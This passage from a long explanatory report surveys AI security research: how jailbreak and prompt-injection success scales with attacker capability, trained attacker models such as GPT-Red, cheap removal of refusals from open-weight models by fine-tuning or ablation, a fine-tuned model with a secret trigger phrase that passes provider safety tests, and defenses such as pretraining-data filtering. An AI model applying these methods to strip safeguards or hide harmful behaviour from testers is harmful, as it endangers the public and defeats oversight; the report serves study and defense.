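The middle value among these targets is about 1.2, much higher than the median curve's −0.79, and it gives a success rate of 77% at equal capability instead of 31%. With 1.2 in the formula and g at 0.1, the success rate is about 45% at a lag of eight months and 58% at five months. So the percentages above could easily be several times too low. The effect of the lag on the attacker's odds is more reliable because it depends only on the slope. Shortening the lag from eight months to five multiplies the odds by about 1.7 whichever constant one uses.

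The curve also provides weaker evidence that capability makes a target harder to attack than that it makes a model a better attacker. In a fit to a single target, the target's capability score is fixed, so the slope shows only how much better attackers do as they improve. Testing whether a target's own capability protects it requires comparing different targets, which also differ in safety training. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

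Differences between targets are also large compared with the effect of time. Leaving out the early Llamas, the constant differs by 4.48 between the most and least resistant targets. At the median slope, that equals 2.6 logits of capability, or 26 months of progress if g is 0.1. A developer who neglects safety training could lose far more than a few months of lead is worth. This fits AISI's finding that capability and robustness barely correlate across products. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in a public prompt injection competition, that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability.

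*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives a rough check on newer models, using three of the same four methods against Anthropic's models. The attackers were open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters and no refusals, and were almost certainly much less capable than their targets. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models classified it as harmful. The study ran two of the methods on all 7,826 harmful requests for each target.

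| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which revises its attempts after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP, which makes one persuasive request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

The TAP results are close to what the median curve predicts for an attacker that scores 0.75 against targets that score around 0.9. Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against TAP came from not replying. Across the two methods, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the attack success rates were nearly equal (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8).

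The PAP results are harder to reconcile with the curve. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, and PAP worked about 18 times as often against it as against Fable 5. Franco had to use a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so part of the difference could come from the attacker. But on the median curve, an increase that large would require the attacker to gain 1.7 logits on its target, for example by going from 0.75 to 0.94 while the target stayed the same. That seems far too large a gain between two Qwen models of similar size. More likely, Anthropic changed something between the two releases that made Fable 5.1 easier to persuade. Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 in another test, where TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

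### Will human attackers fall behind?

Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective. They gave the human attacker an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. On the median curve, such a person would succeed on about 30% of requests against a model that scores 0.90, 11% against one at 0.95, and 2% against one at 0.98. People's abilities stay roughly fixed while models improve, so the gap between a human attacker and a new model should keep growing.

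The 0.898 is an assumption. Nobody measured the scores of skilled jailbreakers, and someone who is excellent at jailbreaking might do badly on a chemistry exam. Nobody checked that a curve fitted to models also describes people, either.

Some evidence since then supports the forecast. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, removed the attacks that people had written, and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and better when it could test its ideas on the target. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

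Most human attempts in the competition failed, even though participants could see the target's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts in all and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 tries. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most robust model to 8.5% against the least robust.

But those participants broke all 13 models, and AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or at the UK and US government institutes. All 28 can be constructed without a language model, and 19 use ciphers. Franco had found that standard ciphers and templates succeeded less than 0.2% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable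 5. The experts' versions may have worked because the experts designed them for particular safeguards, though some of these jailbreaks are also older.

Experts can still break in when the average success rate is low. The curve shows how often an attacker succeeds on a batch of requests, but a developer has to worry about the best result anyone gets, because once one person finds a universal jailbreak, everyone can use it, even if 463 others failed.

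Nasr and colleagues compare attacks on language models with attacks in two older fields. Against image classifiers, simple programs found attacks far more effectively than any person could. In ordinary computer security, people use automated tools but still supply most of the new ideas. Language models looked more like computer security in 2025, when competition participants collectively beat defenses that automated search couldn't. GPT-Red's results suggest that prompt injection, at least, is becoming more like attacking image classifiers.

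The forecast also assumes that human attackers work alone, which many no longer do. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reported that one person using an agent from the security company Dreadnode ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The person described the goals in plain language, and the agent chose the methods, ran them and scored the results. An attacker like this improves whenever the agent does. The person can still contribute, since Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice on strategy. So the forecast probably holds on average for people who type every prompt themselves, but not for people who direct a capable model.

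### Small models trained to attack

Training can change a model's skill at attacking independently of its other abilities, so using one general test for both sides can be misleading. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters to write prompt injections. They trained it on part of a benchmark of 560 cases in which an agent reads planted instructions while doing a task, then tested it on the whole benchmark.

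| Target | Before training | After training, per attempt | After training, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 70% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 18% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna, not used in training | 0% | 21% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, not used in training | 0% | 7% | 22% |

No plausible change in the attacker's MMLU-Pro score could explain this. The attacker was still a small model, and the targets were presumably still far ahead in general ability.

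The training was difficult for a reason that also involves the gap. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a group of K injections for the same case and learns by comparing those that worked with those that didn't. If each one succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success is about 56% when the attacker's success rate, s, is 5%, but only 1.6% when s is 0.1%, and zero when the attacker never succeeds. If the target is far enough ahead, the attacker therefore fails and can't learn from its failures.

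Yin and colleagues got around this by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally. The steps between targets had to be small. When they left out the middle target, the attacker's success rate against Terra within ten attempts fell from 45% to 1.6%. Attackers can use the same method because developers sell models at many levels of robustness. A model's greater robustness therefore protects it less if attackers can practice on weaker related models.

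The attacker's skill also carried over to a later model. After extra training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 82% of cases. It then succeeded on 74% against Muse Spark 1.3 without further training, although Meta had reported that the new version resisted prompt injections better. An attacker trained against one release may therefore need little more training to succeed against the next.

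### Training both sides against each other

OpenAI made GPT-Red by training an attacker and several defending models together. The attacker earned rewards for valid prompt injections, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, dropped when the defender learned to resist that approach, and rose again with the next one. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. The defender also became steadily more robust on tests it hadn't trained on, and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn.

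Both the attacking and defending models improved, but OpenAI kept the attacker private and released the improved defender. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded in the competition scenarios. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and was only slightly behind GPT-5.6 in general capability, so training must explain much of its low success rate. GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of one class of chat-based injections, and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%. The process used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models, which few other developers could afford.

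Yet Yin and colleagues' tiny attacker succeeded on 18% of single attempts against one version of GPT-5.6 and 70% against another. This isn't directly comparable with Wallace and colleagues' result, because Yin and colleagues attacked Luna and Terra instead of the flagship Sol, set the models to reason for less time, and used different scenarios. But the difference is large enough to suggest that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's kinds of attack better than it learned to resist prompt injection in general. Wallace and colleagues also found some sign of this when they tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and kinds of task that they had kept out of training, where its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

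### More attempts and better tools

The median curve covers at most 25 attempts per request, but a real attacker can make more. If 10% of requests succeed within 25 attempts, and every attempt on every request has the same chance of success, 34% would succeed within 100. The true figure would be lower, because repeated attempts help little with the hardest requests. In Franco's tests, about half of the successes that TAP first recorded against each of the two Fable models came at its first step, and few were left by the third.

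An attacker might gain more by using a better model. The fixed-lag calculation assumes that attackers use models some months behind the target, which is reasonable if they need open weights to remove the attacking model's refusals. If they can get the newest closed model to write the attacks, the lag is zero, and the success rate on the median curve rises from 10% to 31%.

Developers can make it difficult to use their models to develop attacks by training the models to refuse and by banning accounts that ask. But researchers have already used Claude Opus models to improve attacks, and a criminal could describe the same work as security testing. Someone who jailbreaks a leading model can also ask it to help attack that same model or its rivals. Attackers therefore lag behind developers by the age of the best model that will help with an attack, which may be shorter than the time open-weight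 models take to catch up.

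## What happens to trained defenses when attackers hold the weights?

Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from open-weight models before using them as attackers. Anyone who holds a model's weights can do this, often for a few dollars, and the model keeps almost all of its knowledge and skill. Refusal training therefore gives the developer of an open-weight model little protection against a determined attacker, while each increase in capability makes the model more useful to that attacker.

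### Why removing refusals leaves the knowledge in place

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. By the time safety training starts, a virology model has already learned from many papers and textbooks how viruses grow. Safety training is much shorter and mostly changes how the model responds to certain requests. Unless the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data, the knowledge is still in the model, and an attacker only has to change how the model responds.

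Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how little safety training changes. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. The researchers took harmful questions with harmful answers already written out, and compared the probabilities from a safety-trained model with those from the same model before safety training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position k in the answer is

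D(k) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the safety-trained model's probability that token x comes next, q(x) is the original model's probability, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical.

In both the Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the aligned and base versions differed much more in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two versions continued it in much the same way. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

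They also showed why training might stop there. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers began each answer with an apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can get good results just by making such openings more likely. Little in the usual training teaches the model to refuse later in an answer. People who write example answers don't write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, which by then nearly always begin with a refusal when the request is harmful.

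A shallow change is easy to reverse. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its answers.

When a model refuses a request, its internal activity also shows a recognizable pattern. That activity is a long list of numbers at any moment, and researchers call a pattern in those numbers a direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that suppressing one direction stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

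Later research found that refusal has a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers suppressed one. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

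The two main methods for removing trained defenses build on these findings. Fine-tuning trains the model to comply. Refusal ablation edits the weights, without further training, to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 work for this. The best evidence about newer models comes from attempts to break them.

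### Defenses that don't come with the download

The classifiers, account bans and repairs that back up a closed model's refusals depend on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a downloaded copy. Safety tests done before release also become less informative. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer tests one model, but other people may fine-tune it, merge it with others or build it into an agent, and then share the result. None of these versions has to go through the original tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. An attacker may therefore be able to download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

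### How the cost of removal fell

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that removing safety training takes little data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests and answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. With ten examples, the share of requests that got an answer with the highest harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. With 50 examples, the Llama rate reached 80.3%. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

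Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. After the same researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests that received answers with the highest harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Removing safety training from larger models was not much harder. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned version refused five (0.6%). Its scores did not fall on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (62% before and 63% after), or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (82% before and 83% after).

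*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing a model's refusals took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The researchers used standard fine-tuning methods to remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The result was a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone could add to their own copy of the model, so, like a universal jailbreak, it has to be made only once.

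The best closed models are far more expensive to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about $14,000 worth of attacks without a universal jailbreak. That is 5,600 times the cost of removing Llama 3's refusals. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but the gap is so large that a more careful comparison is unlikely to reverse it.

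The newest open-weight models are also much larger than Llama 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. If the cost of removing trained defenses grew in proportion to size, $2.50 would become a little over $100. The real cost is probably higher, because a model this large needs many processors working together. Most people couldn't do this at home, but once one well-equipped group has done it, others can use the result.

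AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced its new Kimi model's hacking abilities before publishing the weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests at FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

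AISI measured how long its experts took to break open and closed models. They broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as poorly defended closed ones. Developers who keep their weights private can therefore build better defenses, though some have not done so.

### Measuring the safety gap

The harm from a model stripped of its refusals depends on what the model can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures this for models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

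An ideal test would ask for real help with weapons and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, but people who could answer them would probably also know more about weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the four options, so a refusal couldn't lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers had one language model write 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another judge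 the replies.

Researchers removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by refusal ablation. The table gives the biology results. Each score is that model version's accuracy multiplied by its compliance.

| Model and parameters | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning | Score after ablation |
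|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | no result |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | no result |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
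| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Removing the defenses hardly affected accuracy in most cases. The largest Llama model answered 85% of the biology questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, while its compliance rose from 3% to 80%. Where ablation worked, it raised compliance to between 98% and 100% in every model with at least 7 billion parameters.

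The safety gap generally widens with model size. For the fine-tuned Llama models, it grows from 0.32 at 1 billion parameters to 0.65 at 405 billion. It dips slightly at 70 billion, where the released model already answered 18% of the harmful requests. Cybersecurity scores after fine-tuning also rise with size, from 0.21 for the smallest Llama model to 0.54 for the largest.

The two methods differed more in their effect on the quality of ordinary answers. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the quality of the replies. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 93% to 70%, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The score fell less for the larger models, from 97% to 84% at 70 billion parameters and from 97% to 92% at 405 billion. Ablation changed the score by no more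 than two percentage points for any Llama model. An attacker with a large model therefore loses little answer quality by fine-tuning and almost none by ablation.

Even fine-tuning on only safe answers made the models comply with many harmful requests they had previously refused. The training sets had 50 or 1,000 examples, including many refusals of harmful requests. After training on 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 86% of the harmful biology requests, up from about 0%. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could remove its safeguards this way without noticing, and then offer it to the public.

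The score is only a rough measure of danger. Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones. If it is worse at the dangerous ones, the score is too high. Picking the right answer from a list is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, which inflates the small models' scores most. After a correction for guessing, the biology accuracy of the ablated Llama models rises from 41% at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 70 billion, a larger relative increase than the uncorrected rise from 56% to 82%.

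The study covered two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers couldn't produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama model.

### What an attacker gets from a better open model

The safety gap can widen for two reasons, and only one of them helps attackers. Let a be a model's accuracy, c₀ its compliance as released, and c₁ its compliance after removal. If removal doesn't change accuracy, the gap is

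a × (c₁ − c₀)

The gap grows if the model knows more, which raises a, or if the developer trains it to refuse more reliably, which lowers c₀. But an attacker who removes the refusals gets a × c₁, which doesn't depend on c₀.

Among the ablated Qwen models, the gap between scores before and after refusals are removed grows from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 72 billion. About three-fifths of this growth comes from the larger model's better refusals, and the rest from its higher score after removal. Most of the released Llama models score close to zero, so nearly all of the growth in that family comes from higher scores after removal. About half of the proportional increase in the ablated Llama models' scores from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters comes from greater accuracy, and the other half from removal working better on the larger models.

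Better refusal training seems to have made little difference to c₁. As released, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with almost none of the harmful biology requests, Llama 3.3 with 18%, and an earlier 70-billion-parameter version with 39%. After ablation, they complied with 98%, 99% and 100%. A developer who tested only the released models would have thought the 8-billion-parameter model much safer than the other two, although an attacker could get nearly full compliance from all three.

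Suppose the developer of the virology model publishes the weights of a more capable successor. The old model answered 20% of weapons requests, while the new one answers none because it learned more from its safety training. The new model is safer as released. But if an attacker removes the refusals, both models answer nearly everything, and the new one gives better answers. The developer then loses the safety gained from the added capability, and the attacker benefits from that capability instead.

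This also means that a small safety gap doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model published with no refusal training would have a gap of zero, but it would be as dangerous as a stripped model with the same abilities. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was close to this case. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found, in a joint evaluation published by NIST, that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits, so an attacker who wanted that help didn't have to remove them. Kimi K3's lower capability limited the danger more than its safeguards did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

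Attackers still have to run the stripped model. A model with trillions of parameters needs expensive hardware, and renting it may leave records with the hosting company. Neither obstacle depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse, and the expense falls as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models become more capable.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

A customer can sometimes remove a closed model's refusals through the developer's fine-tuning service, without holding the weights. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked this way. *Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, 2025) found that the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning. It calls such a model an "evil twin", as capable as the original but without its safety limits.

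The provider can still try to stop this by inspecting the training data, adding examples of its own, testing the finished model and watching how the customer uses it. Qi and colleagues tried the first three in 2023, and each helped but had a weakness.

The researchers checked their 100 harmful examples with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The fine-tuning service's own checks flagged none. GPT-4, a much more capable model, gave all 100 the highest harm rating. A provider with more capable models can therefore inspect training data better, which helps the defender. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, designed to make the model put obedience first. GPT-4 and the moderation tools flagged none of these, and after training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harm rating to 87.3%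 of harmful requests. Training on ordinary data such as Alpaca can also weaken refusals, and inspection can't prevent this because the data contains nothing harmful to flag.

Adding safe examples was more effective. When the researchers mixed 100 examples of refusals with the 100 harmful ones, the share of answers with the highest harm rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A provider can require such examples, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can leave them out.

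Testing the finished model can catch damage that the data inspection missed, but a customer can train the model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, it gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests and looked nearly as safe as the original model. Adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%.

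After these tests, the provider can still run classifiers on the customer's model, which helps because a secret phrase that turns off refusals doesn't make the answer look harmless. However, a probe that reads the model's internal activity may become less accurate after fine-tuning changes that activity, so the provider would have to retest the probe. The provider can also revoke access if it detects misuse, as Toh and Jain point out.

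These measures cost the provider money and reduce customers' privacy, and AISI warns that even with them, access to fine-tuning can add weaknesses that are hard to fix. These results are from 2023, and today's inspection models are far better than GPT-4, but attackers can also use better models, including to write training data that looks harmless. The provider's main advantage is that a malicious customer has to get past every one of several checks.

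### Using a stripped model to attack closed ones

An attacker can use a model stripped of its trained defenses to write jailbreaks and prompt injections against closed models, as well as to get dangerous information. The stripped model won't refuse, and if it runs on private hardware, no developer can ban the user. The attacker can also train it further to specialize in attacks.

The way someone removes a model's refusals affects its usefulness as an attacker more than multiple-choice scores suggest, because an attacker has to write fluent, coherent messages that persuade the target and adapt to its replies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 23 percentage points of answer quality after fine-tuning on harmful examples but only one point after ablation, so the fine-tuned version would probably be a poor attacker.

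Anyone can use an open-weight model whose trained defenses have been removed, so attackers have at least the capability of the best one available. Releasing a better open-weight model can make every closed model already in service easier to attack, even if the new model is less capable than all of them and has too little knowledge of virology to be dangerous by itself.

Developers can use stripped models to test their own defenses, but a leading developer already has more capable models and can train them to attack without refusing, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Stripped open-weight models are more useful to people who don't have such a model, including academic researchers, small security firms and criminals.

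## Can any protection survive in open weights?

The developer of an open-weight model can try to make its refusals harder to remove, or keep dangerous capabilities out of the model so that an attacker gains less by removing the refusals. In the earlier formula for what an attacker gets from a stripped model, a × c₁, durable refusals would lower c₁, the model's compliance after an attack. Leaving out dangerous knowledge lowers a, the model's accuracy on dangerous topics.

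A missing capability should be harder to restore than a suppressed behavior, because the attacker has to find the missing knowledge and supply it to the model. Experiments so far support this, but mainly for narrow factual knowledge in fairly small models.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training applies the idea of adversarial training to a model's weights. The developer trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks instead of jailbreaks. A simple version has four steps:

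1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much harmful ability the copy has after this attack.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy, while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.
4. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

If θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for its weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for the θ that minimizes

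R(θ) + λ × average of H(A(θ))

R is the model's error on ordinary tasks, H is its harmful ability, and the average covers many simulated attacks. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. Standard safety training uses H(θ) instead of H(A(θ)), so it makes the released model safer but doesn't account for what fine-tuning would do to it.

Each update to the original model requires simulating a complete attack. If that attack lasts 50 steps, the update takes roughly 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one. A real attacker can train for 5,000 steps, or use different data or settings. As with jailbreaks, training against one set of attacks may give little protection against others.

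The best-known method of this kind is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. Its inventors reported in 2024 that its safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two later evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The paper left TAR out of its own comparison because the method was resource-intensive and delicate.

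They compared their approach with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity. In one version, the developer also disturbs that activity during training to bring out the unwanted behavior, then trains the model against that behavior. This version closely resembles TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's activity instead of its weights.

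None of these methods has resisted attack for long. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In their review of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run a few hundred more.

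One of their experiments suggests why these protections fail. When they fine-tuned the circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the models quickly began answering questions about hazardous biology again. Since the articles are unlikely to have taught them the answers, circuit breaking had probably made the knowledge harder to use without removing it, and almost any further training might make it usable again.

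### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop their models from learning the knowledge at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model could then check whether each of the others was about the unwanted topics. Running this model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

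In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. That is far more than the dangerous material alone, because a word such as "pathogen" also appears in harmless medical writing. In the milder version, they used the second stage for the last part of pretraining, which cut the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

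They tested the models on WMDP, the question set Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Many of its biology questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than the circuit-broken ones, so the filter did not remove quite everything the test measures.

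The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology. These tests may miss subtler losses that the vaccine lab from the earlier example might notice. Filtering removes the same knowledge for everyone, while refusals can depend on what a user asks for.

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous-biology documents themselves. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it didn't increase the filtered models' biology scores at all.

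| Protection | Size of the models | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | various | fewer than 100 examples can reverse it |
| Earlier methods applied after pretraining | various | several hundred steps or fewer can undo them |
| Filtered training data, in an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025) | up to 0.5 billion | resisted attacks of up to 500 steps |
| Filtered pretraining data, in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps |

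A year later, in July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published research priorities with more than 100 contributors. The document describes curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. This is more than the $2.50 it took to remove Llama 3's refusals, but the difference would deter hardly anyone who wanted a biological weapon.

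The data could cost much more. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They avoided this expense in their own attack because the data already existed.

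Filtering training data differs from refusal training in how much an attacker must already know. A beginner can remove refusals without knowing the subject, because the model still has the knowledge. To restore filtered knowledge, an attacker has to know which documents matter and where to find them, and someone who knows that needs the model less.

However, only one attacker has to retrain the model, since others can then use the retrained version. More capable models could also help attackers find and sort the documents, much as Llama helped the researchers build their filter.

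### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model if the prompt can supply the information the model lacks. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

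Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness, because it made the models worse at using hazardous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both protections resisted some other attacks better than models with only one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information through a search tool, a person could search for it too, so the model adds little. This argument is good when the information is a single fact in a single abstract, but weaker when it is scattered across many technical papers. A beginner may be unable to tell which papers are relevant or reconcile their methods, while a capable model with a search tool can do both, so the weakness probably becomes more serious as models improve.

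### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking ability

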